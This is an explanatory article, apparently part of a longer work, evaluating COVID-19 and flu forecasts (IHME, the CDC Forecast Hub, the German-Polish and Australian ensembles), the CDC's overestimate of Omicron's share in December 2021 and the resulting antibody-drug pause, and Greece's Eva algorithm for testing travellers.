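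Chin and colleagues also checked how well IHME and three other models forecast New York's daily deaths up to two weeks ahead. If the models' 95% intervals had been well calibrated, about 5% of the daily counts would have fallen outside them.

| Model | First forecast | Daily deaths outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME, original version | 25 March | 46% |
| IHME, revised 2 April | | 26% |
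| IHME, revised 4 May | | 47% |
| Youyang Gu | 2 April | 31% |
| University of Texas at Austin | 14 April | 15% one day ahead, 68% fourteen days ahead |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | 16 April | 40% one day ahead, 9% fourteen days ahead |

The April revision widened IHME's intervals to roughly 300 to 2,000 deaths a day, but the reported number still fell outside them a quarter of the time. The May revision narrowed the intervals again, and the reported number fell outside them nearly twice as often. Los Alamos had the best intervals beyond the first few days, but its forecasts began after the last state lockdown had started. Across all four models, only about one prediction in ten came within 10% of the reported number.

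Problems with the data caused some of the misses. Five sources gave different daily death counts for New York, and after a correction one of them showed a negative number of deaths for 19 April. The *New York Times*, whose counts IHME used, began to include probable COVID-19 deaths on 7 May, three days after IHME's second revision. This change may explain part of that version's poor result. The comparison also covers only one wave in one state, so a team that misjudged the wave once was likely to miss many days in a row.

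Chin and colleagues link exaggerated expectations of hospital demand to harm. Under a directive of 25 March, New York's hospitals discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes to free beds, and more than 5,800 people died in the state's nursing homes. IHME's forecasts almost certainly didn't prompt the directive, since they began the same day, and these figures don't show how many deaths the transfers caused. But the figures suggest that overestimating demand is not always safer than underestimating it.

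Chin and colleagues wanted models to pass tests with rules fixed in advance, as in a clinical trial, before officials saw the results. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub came close to this, but the CDC was already using the forecasts while the Hub tested them.

### How the Forecast Hub combined its teams

The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the Hub in April 2020. Every week, universities, companies, government laboratories and a few individuals submitted forecasts for one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts covered the country, each state and, for cases, more than 3,000 counties. Every team used the same format, with 23 *quantiles* for deaths and seven for cases. A quantile is a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, so the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of a 95% interval. The Hub archived every submission before the outcome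 was known, so teams could not remove forecasts that turned out badly.

The organisers asked for "unconditional" forecasts, which had to allow for everything that might happen in the coming weeks, including new restrictions. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports that most teams instead assumed that policies, behaviour and the virus would develop in one particular way. Their submissions were partly scenario projections, but the Hub scored them as forecasts.

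Each week the Hub combined the submissions into an ensemble. At first it took the mean of the teams' values at each quantile, but in July 2020 it switched to the median because submissions were occasionally absurd. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Ohio, which reported a large backlog of deaths in February 2021. Two teams' forecasts for the state then differed by orders of magnitude. If five teams put the top of their 95% interval at 300, 320, 350, 400 and 9,000 deaths, the median is 350, while the mean is 2,074, which is useless because it is far from every team's value.

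In a new epidemic, it is hard to improve a combined forecast by giving more weight to teams with good records. Ray and colleagues found that some teams went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks, so a team's recent scores were a poor guide to its later ones. They concluded that an unweighted median was a good choice for officials, and that weights could help where some teams had a stable record. The Hub adopted weights for deaths only in November 2021.

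The median can also hide disagreement. Suppose three teams give 95% intervals of 90–110, 190–210 and 290–310. The median of the lower ends is 190 and the median of the upper ends is 210. The ensemble's interval is therefore as narrow as each team's, even though the teams disagree about whether the number will be near 100, 200 or 300. If the Hub instead treated each team as equally likely to be right, the interval would run from roughly 90 to 310.

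Combining forecasts cannot remove an error that all the teams share. The CDC's *Behind the Model* gives the example of a dataset that leaves out part of the population. If every team uses it, the ensemble has the same gap. Agreement among thirty models may therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears, like agreement among several outbreak alerts based on one newspaper article.

### Deaths: a good average record

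Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths between late April 2020 and late October 2021. The table shows some of the results for the 50 states, averaged over horizons of one to four weeks. *Relative WIS* is a model's weighted interval score divided by the baseline's, adjusted for how difficult the model's forecasts were. A value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline, which predicts the same number of deaths as last week.

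| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes (best single model) | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% | 47% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 59% | 25% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |

The ensemble was only slightly more accurate than the best single model, but in April 2020 nobody could have known which model that would be. The ensemble was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It produced the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. That consistency is more useful than an occasional best forecast to an official who can't tell which team will be right next month.

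IHME had by then replaced its bell curve with a model that does represent infections. The new model's average error was well below the baseline's, but its intervals were still much too narrow.

*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) found that most models' four-week-ahead forecasts of deaths in 2021 did worse than a naive baseline, whereas 18 of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated had beaten it. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Colonna and colleagues used a method from research on expert judgement that weights calibration far more than narrow intervals, which favours a baseline with wide intervals. Both evaluations found that many teams were overconfident and that the Hub's ensemble did well.

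Accuracy fell quickly as teams forecast further ahead. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, and for the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times the error at one week. The long-range forecasts mainly erred by underestimating the chance that deaths would rise again. The baseline, which assumed no change from last week, also became a poor guide after a month, though it was reasonable for the next week. Compared with it, the models were therefore more useful at four weeks, when 19 of them beat it, than at one week, when only 11 did.

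The averages also don't show that teams generally forecast too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was receding. In waves that Cramer and colleagues examined in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained it at least 95% of the time, but were so wide that a hospital could hardly have used them for planning.

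### Cases: 9.7 million forecasts

Case forecasts would have been more useful than death forecasts, because people usually test positive well before the deaths from the same wave appear in the data. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from July 2020 to December 2021, nearly all for individual counties.

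Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the outcomes at any geographic scale. Some teams' 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of the outcomes, and only one team, LNQ-ens1, reached 90% at every scale. That team combined three machine-learning models, using weights its members chose by hand each week. It stopped submitting in June 2021, so it never forecast Delta or Omicron, and its short description doesn't show which part of the method made it successful.

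The Hub's ensemble did at least as well as the baseline in every state, but it failed when cases surged. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, its 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the states' and territories' outcomes even one week ahead. Coverage again fell below half as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 because of repeated failures. In the last set it posted, the cases later reported were outside the 95% interval for most locations at every horizon, and the ensemble's score was the worst of the period.

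The baseline always predicts no change, yet it beat most teams even while cases were rising or falling fast, because its intervals were wide. The Hub set their width using all the weekly changes previously seen in that place, counting each one as both a possible rise and a possible fall. If cases had once jumped by 5,000 in a week, the baseline allowed for another jump of 5,000. The ensemble and other models often predicted a rise or fall in the big waves, but the changes they predicted were too slow and their intervals were too narrow. Recalibration, which adjusts intervals based on past errors, might have corrected some of this overconfidence, but it would not have predicted when the next wave would start.

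### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

Suppose 1% of people who test positive die, about three weeks later. If a state reports 50,000 cases this week, a forecaster can expect about 500 deaths in the third week from now, because the people who will die are already ill. Forecasters have no equally good early sign for cases, because many of the people who will test positive in three weeks haven't caught the virus yet, and whether they do depends on what they and the people around them do in the meantime.

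Of the 28 death models, 24 used case counts as an input. Lopez and colleagues note that French forecasts of hospital admissions, which also did well, used local case reports too. Researchers have made modest gains by using internet searches, medical claims and online surveys as early signs of cases. Results from wastewater were mixed.

A forecast of deaths that relies on cases also needs a stable ratio of deaths to cases. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) describes how this ratio changed in Germany in late 2020. Total cases had plateaued, and several models predicted that deaths would level off too. But deaths kept rising because infections were still increasing among the oldest people, who were the most likely to die. Most models did not account for age.

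Deaths rise weeks after the infections that cause them. This delay makes deaths predictable but also less useful for decisions about restrictions.

### Turning points

Lopez and colleagues classified each state's weeks by whether cases were increasing, peaking, decreasing or at a low point. Teams predicted an increase most often for weeks when cases were peaking, which means they recognised the wave too late.

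A model that assumes unchanged behaviour will almost inevitably overestimate cases when people become more cautious. Suppose a state has 10,000 cases a week and the number is growing by 50% a week. If nothing changes, it will have about 50,600 a week after four weeks. If people become frightened after two weeks and see fewer friends, so that cases fall by 20% in each of the next two weeks, it will have 14,400. The forecast is then three and a half times too high, even though the team measured the initial growth rate correctly. The model makes the opposite error, forecasting too few cases, when restrictions end or a more transmissible variant arrives.

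Only three of the 26 case models assumed that distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. This assumption did not guarantee success, because modellers also had to guess when behaviour would change and by how much. Only one of the three, from Columbia University, beat the baseline both for states and nationally. Another, UCLA-SuEIR, had the lowest coverage of all for its death forecasts.

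A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts. If people stay home because they read that cases are about to quintuple, and cases then don't quintuple, the forecast gets a bad score even though it was useful. Cramer and colleagues mention this feedback as a difficulty, but nobody can tell from a score whether a forecast missed because of feedback or ordinary error.

### Germany and Poland, 2020–2021

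Thirteen teams also forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in Germany and Poland. Bracher and colleagues deposited the study's evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, so that they could not pick whichever measure favoured their ensemble. For German cases, the ensemble's average weighted interval score, where lower is better, was 38% below the baseline's one week ahead but only 2% below two weeks ahead.

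In early November Germany introduced a partial lockdown and changed its testing rules. Cases levelled off, but many models, including the ensemble, kept predicting growth. One of the quickest to adapt was a crowd forecast, made up of predictions that experts and laypeople entered on a website. They could account for a new restriction on the day the government announced it, before it affected the data. However, two of the mathematical models also adapted quickly, without any information about restrictions.

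The second half of the study ran from January to April 2021. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022) report in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* that the ensemble was consistently among the best methods in this calmer period, when restrictions hardly changed. But most of the teams failed to predict that the Alpha variant would make falling case numbers rise in late February. They had discussed Alpha repeatedly in their calls, and British and Danish data had shown how fast it could spread. German sequencing data were sparse, though, and most of the models could not represent two variants. Two teams added the second variant on 1 March, after the upturn had become visible, and one of them went straight from the most optimistic forecast of all to the most pessimistic.

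Only one model had predicted an upturn as early as 15 February. It extrapolated trends county by county, so it may have picked up early growth in a few states. But it had also predicted upturns earlier in the same decline that didn't happen. Evaluators who looked only at the weeks when a trend changed would reward any model that constantly predicts change, so nobody should choose a model on its turning points alone.

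Two Polish teams made the study's best forecast of a turning point, correctly predicting that cases would peak around the beginning of April. They had expected the government to tighten restrictions on 27 March, as it did, and thought that the season might also help. The ensemble predicted continued growth because it used the median of the forecasts, and two outlying forecasts have little effect on a median even when they are better informed.

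Over both halves of the study, the ensemble's death forecasts were well calibrated even four weeks ahead. Its 95% intervals for cases four weeks ahead contained only 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland, and the ensemble did not beat the baseline at three and four weeks.

### Australia's ensemble, 2020–2022

Australia's government paid a small group of teams to forecast daily cases up to 28 days ahead for every state and territory. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 100,000 of these predictions, which they had produced themselves, in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*. They compared each model with the ensemble rather than with a naive baseline, so their results are more informative about the value of combining models than about the value of forecasting.

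Each model supplied 2,000 simulated paths for the epidemic, and the ensemble drew equally on every team. This method keeps disagreements between teams in the forecast intervals, whereas the American method of taking the median can lose them. The teams met every week to review one another's results and could leave out a model that looked wrong. The ensemble was the best or second-best forecast about two-thirds of the time.

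The forecasts still tended to show much larger peaks than Australia eventually had, and to be too low at the start of a wave. They did worst in the first Omicron wave in early 2022, when the government had just given up trying to suppress the virus. They were first too low and then too high, with intervals that were too narrow. They also put the peaks about two weeks too late, at a time when staff absences were disrupting food supplies and officials badly wanted to know when the wave would end. Several things had changed at once: vaccines protected less well against Omicron, the share of infections that showed up as cases was shifting, and schools were on holiday. Moss and colleagues maintain that the forecasts were useful anyway, because they told the government that the peak was only weeks away.

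A few months later the same teams did foresee a turning point. Their forecasts of 11 June 2022 showed cases falling everywhere, in line with recent counts. On 16 June they received genetic data from New South Wales and used them to estimate how much faster the BA.5 variant was spreading than its predecessors. Their next forecasts showed cases rising in every state and territory, although the reported totals showed no sign of a rise. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July. As with the Polish peak, the forecasters succeeded because they knew about the cause of the change before it affected the counts. One success doesn't establish how often this would work, but it suggests that data on variants, behaviour and planned restrictions are more useful near turning points than another model fitted to the same case numbers.

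### The American hubs in 2025–26

The CDC now runs the COVID-19 Forecast Hub itself, alongside FluSight, the influenza forecasting project it began in 2013. Both have shifted their focus from cases to hospital admissions. Since June 2025, the COVID-19 hub has also accepted forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19.

The ensembles remain hard to beat consistently, though individual models can do better in a given season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that FluSight's ensemble was among the top performers every year, while no type of model was consistently best. *Season summary 2025*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group, reports that the best flu model in the winter before last had a lower, and so better, average WIS than the ensemble (128.6 against 140.8). It also finds that most teams' extreme quantiles were too close together.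 *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that models written by Google's AI scored 26 against the ensemble's 29 in a retrospective test on COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25.

The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of April 8, 2026* (2026) reports that forecasts in the 2025–26 flu season again became less accurate when admissions changed rapidly, though it doesn't say by how much. By then 31 groups were contributing 40 forecasts. The ensemble predicted between 230 and 4,100 admissions nationally for the week ending 25 April, and the upper figure is almost 18 times the lower one. A range that wide reflects the uncertainty, but it does little to help a hospital manager plan.

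The CDC's separate outlook for the whole season, issued in August 2025, had similarly mixed results. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the combined peak of respiratory illness was within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected.

Missing reports may have made the flu forecasts worse. When the CDC published the April forecast, fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week, both nationally and in each of 31 states.

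## The American estimate of Omicron's share in December 2021

In December 2021, the CDC overestimated how fast Omicron was replacing Delta, using the same kind of genetic data that later helped Australia's forecasters foresee the BA.5 wave in June 2022. On 20 December the agency estimated that Omicron had caused 73.2% of American infections in the week ending 18 December. Eight days later it cut the figure to 22.5%. Between the two estimates, federal officials paused the distribution of two drugs that worked against Delta but not against Omicron.

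Doctors needed to know the share because an ordinary COVID-19 test doesn't show which variant a patient has. Laboratories identify the variant by *sequencing* a sample, or reading the virus's genetic code, but they sequence only some positive tests.

### Four nowcasts in three weeks

The United States confirmed its first case of Omicron on 1 December. The CDC added the variant to its weekly nowcast on 14 December and then repeatedly revised its estimates. The table gives Omicron's share of infections, with 95% prediction intervals for the later estimates.

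| Week ending | Published 14 December | Published 20 December | Published 28 December | Published 4 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December | 2.9% | 12.6% | 6.6% | |
| 18 December | | 73.2% (34–94.9%) | 22.5% (15.4–31.5%) | |
| 25 December | | | 58.6% (41.5–74%) | |
| 1 January | | | | 95.4% (92.9–97%) |

The CDC's interval for the 73.2% estimate was 61 percentage points wide, according to figures that Politico reporter David Lim copied from the CDC into a tweet, which The Daily Wire reprinted. The revised estimate still fell below the interval's lower end, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Omicron made up 59% new US cases last week* pointed out, and the old and new intervals did not overlap. The CDC had also revised its estimate for 11 December in both directions, raising it from 2.9% to about 13% and then halving it, according to the blog post *CDC Rolls Back Nowcast Omicron Projections*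 (2021).

Most people saw the 73% estimate without its uncertainty interval. Michigan Public's *Omicron is now the dominant COVID strain in the U.S* (2021) gave it in the headline as the share of new infections. Stobbe (2021), in *Omicron now accounts for 73% of US COVID cases*, reported "nearly a six-fold increase" in Omicron's share in one week. In the revised figures, the share grew about 3.4-fold that week.

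### Extrapolating the last two weeks

Lambrou, Shirk and colleagues at the CDC (2022) report in *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants* that sequences became available a median of 15 days after sample collection. The CDC estimated variant shares for older weeks by counting sequences, weighting each by the number of infections it represented. It had too few sequences for the latest two weeks, so it fitted a model to 21 weeks of data and extrapolated.

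The model was a *multinomial regression*, which estimates the shares of several variants at once. With only Omicron and Delta, it reduces to

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a + b \times t$$

where $p$ is Omicron's share, $t$ is the time in days, $a$ sets the starting level and $b$ the speed of growth. The left side is the logit, as in Google's flu model, and the equation assumes that the odds multiply by the same factor every day. A share of 20% means odds of 0.25. After one doubling the share is 33%, after two it is 50%, and after three it is 67%.

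This is a sensible assumption for a variant with a steady advantage over its rival, but a small error in the growth rate has a large effect after two weeks. Suppose Omicron's share was 1% two weeks ago. It is now 17% if the odds double every 3.2 days, but 56% if they double every two days. Lambrou and colleagues later estimated a doubling time of 3.2 days, with a range of 3.1 to 3.4, but they had data up to late January. On 20 December the CDC had to estimate the growth rate from whatever sequences had arrived in the variant's first weeks.

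### Why the estimate was too high

CDC spokesperson Jasmine Reed told Politico that the interval had been wide partly because Omicron was increasing so fast, and that data arriving later for the same period had contained less Omicron. In a statement published by 13News Now, the agency added that this speed "introduces variability into the model". Omicron's rapid growth explains why the estimate was uncertain, but not why the early sequences contained so much more Omicron than those that arrived later.

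The most likely reason is that laboratories sequenced suspected Omicron samples first. One common test looks for several of the virus's genes, and a mutation in Omicron usually makes it miss the S gene while still finding the others. This *S-gene target failure* lets a laboratory identify probable Omicron cases within a day, and laboratories had good reason to prioritize them.

A laboratory might have 1,000 positive samples, of which 100 are Omicron. If it sequences all 100 of these and 100 of the others in the first week, Omicron makes up 50% of the early results. Its share falls to 10% when the remaining 800 results arrive. Older weeks are already complete, so this bias inflates Omicron's share only in the newest weeks. That makes the variant look both more common and faster-growing than it is, and the extrapolation magnifies both errors. A nowcaster would call this a reporting delay that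 is shorter for one variant than for the other.

The CDC's weights corrected for known oversampling of samples with the missing S gene, but would not necessarily have corrected for a laboratory that sequenced a fair selection and submitted the probable Omicron cases first. Lambrou and colleagues list prioritising such samples, and samples from international travellers, as a possible source of bias in their estimates generally. They don't connect it with the 73%, and the CDC didn't mention it in either of its December statements. The agency has confirmed fast growth and late-arriving data as causes, but has acknowledged sample order only as a possible one.

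The small number of sequences also contributed. David O'Connor, a virologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, thought at the time that the estimate "seemed high" and noted that it relied on relatively few sequences, according to Medical Xpress' *CDC lowers estimate of Omicron's prevalence in U.S* (2021). Lambrou and colleagues also list small numbers of sequences as a limitation for newly emerging variants. But a small random sample is as likely to underestimate a variant's share as to overestimate it, and a prediction interval is supposed to allow for this noise, though not for unrepresentative samples.

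The CDC made a similar error a year later. Its *Interpretive Summary for January 6, 2023* (2023) explains that the nowcast had put XBB.1.5, a new descendant of Omicron, at 41% of infections for the last week of 2022, with a range of 23% to 61%. A week later the agency revised this to 18%, again below the lower end of the range. It attributed the error to the variant's early stage of spread and to data delayed by the holidays. Two misses don't establish how often the intervals failed, and the CDC described the tool as accurate over time. But both misses were overestimates of a fast-growing variant in its first weeks, when officials most want such an estimate.

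### Checking 73% against other figures

Readers could have checked the estimate with simple arithmetic on the day it came out. A share of 12.6% means odds of 0.144. If the odds double every 3.2 days, they grow about 4.6-fold in a week to 0.66, a share of 40%. To reach 73.2%, the odds would have had to grow 19-fold in the week, doubling every 1.7 days.

The 3.2-day figure was not available until February, so a careful checker in December would probably have used a growth rate from Britain, where Omicron cases were doubling about every two days. That rate gives 62%, so the estimate would have looked too high but not absurd.

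The starting point was also a nowcast, and it was too high. Doubling the odds every 3.2 days from the revised starting point of 6.6% gives 24%, close to the revised estimate of 22.5%. In odds, the original estimate was 9.4 times too high. The inflated starting point accounts for a factor of two, and the overestimated growth accounts for the remaining factor of 4.6.

Case counts were a stronger test of the estimates. The CDC's *Interpretive Summary for December 17, 2021* (2021) reported an average of 122,297 new cases a day, only 1.5% more than a week earlier. If there were 120,000 a day in both weeks, the estimates of 20 December would mean that Delta cases fell from about 105,000 a day to 32,000, a drop of almost 70% in a week. The revised estimates would mean a drop from 112,000 to 93,000.

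Such a sudden collapse in Delta has no obvious cause. Greater caution or a shortage of tests would have reduced Omicron cases too. Omicron could not have infected enough people to leave Delta short of hosts, because even a 73% share would have meant only about 600,000 positive tests that week in a country of some 330 million people.

The counts available on 20 December also had a weakness, because they ran only to 15 December and went by the date of the report rather than the date of the test. A surge in the last days of the week would not have shown up yet, which was a reason to wait a few days before trusting either number. When Omicron did take over, the rise in the totals was clear. The CDC's *Interpretive Summary for January 7, 2022* (2022) gives an average of 586,391 cases a day, 86% more than a week earlier, and 27% of tests were positive, up from 7% in the December summary.

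These weekly summaries showed the variant estimates next to the case counts, so readers could compare them. The CDC had announced that it would skip its 24 and 31 December issues for the holidays.

### The pause on two antibody treatments

Monoclonal antibodies are laboratory-made proteins that block the virus. Doctors gave them early in an infection to patients at high risk, and the federal government controlled the supply. Eli Lilly's combination of bamlanivimab and etesevimab and Regeneron's REGEN-COV both worked well against Delta, but laboratory tests suggested that neither would work against Omicron. The tests suggested that a third product, sotrovimab, still would, but it was scarce.

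The first federal response allowed for uncertainty about the variant. On 22 December, Wisconsin DHS's *Health Alert #37* (2021) passed on federal advice to keep using the two older treatments and to save sotrovimab for patients at the highest risk whose test suggested Omicron, or who lived where Omicron exceeded 20% of cases.

A day later the government went further. FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (2021), from the American drug regulator, announced that the health department's emergency preparedness office would pause further allocations of both older treatments "pending updated data from the CDC". It gave the laboratory results as the reason and did not cite the 73% figure, but other agencies did. On the same day IHS's *Updated FDA Guidance* (2021), from the Indian Health Service, told clinicians that Omicron's frequency "now exceeds 73%" and that they should refer to this figure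 when choosing a treatment. The figure was the central estimate in a range from 34% to 95%, but the guidance presented it as a minimum. The service's own clinics could still order the paused drugs.

Administrators at three hospitals in New York said they would stop using the drugs altogether, according to Medical Xpress. Texas DSHS's *Statement on monoclonal antibody availability* (2021), dated 27 December, reported that five regional infusion centres had run out of sotrovimab. It put Omicron at more than 90% of new cases without giving a source. The state offered the older treatments only to people diagnosed with a non-Omicron infection, but few patients could get such a diagnosis in time. Jeanne Marrazzo, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, said most hospitals could not sequence fast enough to guide an individual's treatment, according to Becker's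 Hospital Review.

Roy (2021), a Republican congressman from Texas, cited the 28 December revision the next day in a letter to the health secretary. He objected to a new federal plan to withhold the older treatments, starting on 3 January, in regions where Omicron exceeded 80%.

The health department dropped the restrictions on 31 December. Its slides for health officials, *Distribution and Administration of COVID-19 Therapeutics* (HHS, 2022), confirm that every state could order both treatments from that date. Officials cited "variability" in Omicron's presence, according to BioPharma Dive, while Medical Xpress (2022) attributed the change to complaints from Republican governors. The updated data that officials had been waiting for during the pause had also arrived. The official notices don't show which of these was decisive.

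The same slides state that the department "never paused allocation" to any region, which contradicts the announcement of 23 December. Perhaps no allocation was due in those eight days. State officials were confused. As late as 10 January, Texas DSHS's *COVID-19 Therapeutics Provider Weekly News Digest* (2022) told clinics that the department had paused all shipments.

### Right direction, wrong date

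O'Connor thought the real mistake was in the timing, and the arithmetic supports this. With the odds doubling every 3.2 days, Omicron's share takes about ten days to rise from 22.5% to 73.2%. The CDC's figure of 73.2% for the week ending 18 December was therefore roughly correct for the week ending 28 December.

This makes the pause easier to defend than the estimate. Projecting forward from the 58.6% for Christmas week puts Omicron's share at a little over 60% on the first day of the pause and about 90% on the last. By luck, the 73% estimate fitted those eight days much better than the week it was supposed to describe, but only for the country as a whole. The pause was national, although Omicron's share varied widely by region. NECN reported that the CDC cut its estimate for New England from 37.7% to 11.1% and put the following week at 45.5%. In New York and New Jersey the share that week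 was 88%, according to Anchorage Daily News' *CDC pares omicron estimate to a still-dominant 59% of new U.S. cases*.

How much an error matters depends on the rule for acting on the estimate. The advice of 22 December set a threshold of 20%. At that threshold, the original and revised national figures would have led to the same decision, but the original and revised figures for New England would have led to opposite decisions. At a threshold of 80%, the two national figures would also have led to the same decision, because both were below it.

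For a patient whose variant is unknown, the chance that one of the older treatments can help is roughly Delta's share of infections. If Omicron's share is 73.2%, that chance is about 27%. If Omicron's share is 22.5%, the chance is 77.5%, nearly three times as high. A hospital that stopped using the drugs on the day of the estimate therefore lost far more benefit than it realized. With sotrovimab gone, the alternative was often no antibody treatment, and two new antiviral pills were only just arriving, in limited quantities. O'Connor likewise pointed out that the remaining Delta patients would lose a treatment that worked.

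The pause in distribution probably did less harm than the decisions to stop treatment. By 29 December, clinics had reported using 2.62 million of the 4.11 million antibody courses shipped to them since the programme began. The other 1.5 million or so were either unused or used without being reported, and any unused courses were not necessarily where patients needed them. The number of Delta patients who went untreated is unknown.

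Resuming distribution also put patients at risk. For the week of 3 to 9 January, the health department allocated about 99,000 courses of the two older treatments, and warned in the same slides that they would not work against Omicron. Omicron then accounted for about 95% of infections. If doctors chose patients without regard to variant, only about one in twenty could have benefited, and the rest risked side effects, including allergic reactions, without any benefit. Florida alone used nearly 13,000 doses of Regeneron's drug in two weeks, according to another report by Medical Xpress (2022). Its governor, Ron DeSantis, said that Omicron patients' symptoms had resolved after treatment, but most patients' symptoms resolve without it, and Regeneron had said that the drug was now ineffective.

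The laboratory evidence was the best argument for acting early. It was correct and did not depend on the nowcast, but it could only show which drugs would fail against Omicron. When each region should stop using them depended on the variant's share, and the nowcast got that date wrong.

Local test results could have helped with that. Late in December, Nathan Grubaugh, a Yale epidemiologist tracking probable Omicron samples in Connecticut, said that more than 80% of cases there were Omicron. The CDC's estimate for New England as a whole was about half as high. In New Mexico, the local figure was lower than the regional one. The state laboratory put Omicron at 60% on 7 January, while the CDC's estimate for the surrounding region was above 98% three days later. New Mexico Department of Health's *Update on Omicron and COVID-19 Therapeutics* (2022) recommended stopping both treatments anyway,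 on the stated grounds that the state expected to reach nearly 100% within a week.

The federal government withdrew the drugs in late January, this time on broader evidence. The National Institutes of Health advised against Lilly's treatment on 19 January and the FDA restricted its use on 24 January, according to the California health department's *Bamlanivimab/Etesevimab Distribution Fact Sheet*. In a message reproduced in North Dakota HHS's *HHS update on COVID-19 therapeutics* (2022), the federal health department cited a CDC estimate that Omicron's share was above 97.8% in every region. The department had compared this estimate with Walgreens pharmacy data, which showed a share above 95% in every state, and with what state health officials were seeing. The withdrawal came about two weeks after the week ending 8 January, which Lambrou and colleagues identify as the first with a national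 share above 95%.

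## Greece's algorithm for testing travellers in 2020

In the summer of 2020, Greece used an algorithm called Eva to select which arriving travellers border staff would test for COVID-19. Eva therefore chose its own samples, whereas the CDC had to estimate Omicron's share from whichever samples laboratories happened to sequence. Eva reserved some tests for groups about which little was known, so that its estimates of their infection rates would not go out of date.

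Greece reopened its borders on 1 July 2020 because its economy depends on tourism. In an interview for WBUR's *Smarter health* (2022), Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania put arrivals at 30,000 to 100,000 a day and testing capacity at about 7,500. The government had planned to choose travellers for testing at random. Kimon Drakopoulos, a data scientist at the University of Southern California, emailed the prime minister to ask about the plan and offer help, and was invited to a meeting within hours, according to USC Today's *How Greece let in tourists and kept out COVID-19*. Drakopoulos and Bastani built the algorithm, called Eva, with two other developers and a group of Greek epidemiologists. It ran from 6 August to 30 October at all 40 ports of entry. In August and September it assigned about 5,400 tests a day, enough for roughly one in six arrivals.

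### From a travel form to a swab

Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, describe a daily cycle:

1. *Form.* At least 24 hours before arrival, each household states its country and region of origin, ages, genders, port of entry and destination.
2. *Grouping.* The program sorts travellers into groups that should have similar infection rates. It starts with one group per country. If a statistical test shows that results from, say, Madrid differ from those in the rest of Spain, it splits Spain in two.
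3. *Estimation.* It nowcasts each group's infection rate from the last two weeks of border tests.
4. *Allocation.* Each morning it divides the day's tests among the groups, within the limits of each port.
5. *Feedback.* Laboratories return the results in 24 to 48 hours, and the program updates its estimates.

Estimation was difficult because only about 0.2% of travellers were infected. If staff test 100 people from a small country and one is positive, the raw rate is 1%, five times the typical rate, on the strength of a single person. Bastani and colleagues found that these raw rates were less accurate on average than assuming that nobody was infected. They therefore pulled each group's rate towards the average of all groups, a method called *empirical Bayes*:

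$$\text{estimate} = \frac{S}{S+n} \times \text{average of all groups} + \frac{n}{S+n} \times \text{group's raw rate}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people from the group tested in the last two weeks, and $S$ is the weight given to the overall average, measured in tests. The program calculates $S$ from the data, and $S$ is smaller when the groups differ more. The estimate is close to the group's own rate when the group has thousands of tests, and close to the overall average when it has only ten.

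The team also tried gradient boosting, a more complex machine-learning method that is often very accurate. They trained it on 67,154 records, then added one invented positive case from one country and trained it again. The changes in other countries' estimates ranged from an 81% fall to a 504% rise. The estimate that fell by 81% had started above 3%, high enough for officials to discuss new travel rules for that country. A government would struggle to defend restricting travellers from one country because of a single test of someone from another. With the simpler formula, an extra positive raises the estimate for its own group and barely affects the others, as long as there are many groups.

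### Dividing 100 tests between two groups

Suppose a port has 100 tests a day and two groups of travellers, A and B, with more than 100 people each. The average infection rate across all groups is 1%, and $S$ is 100. In the last two weeks, staff tested 900 people from A and found 19 positive, and tested 25 from B and found none. The formula gives estimated infection rates of 2.0% for A and 0.8% for B.

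If port officials wanted only to find as many cases as possible today, they would give all 100 tests to A and find two infected people on average. But they would learn nothing about B, and their estimate for B would stay low even if many of its travellers began to arrive infected.

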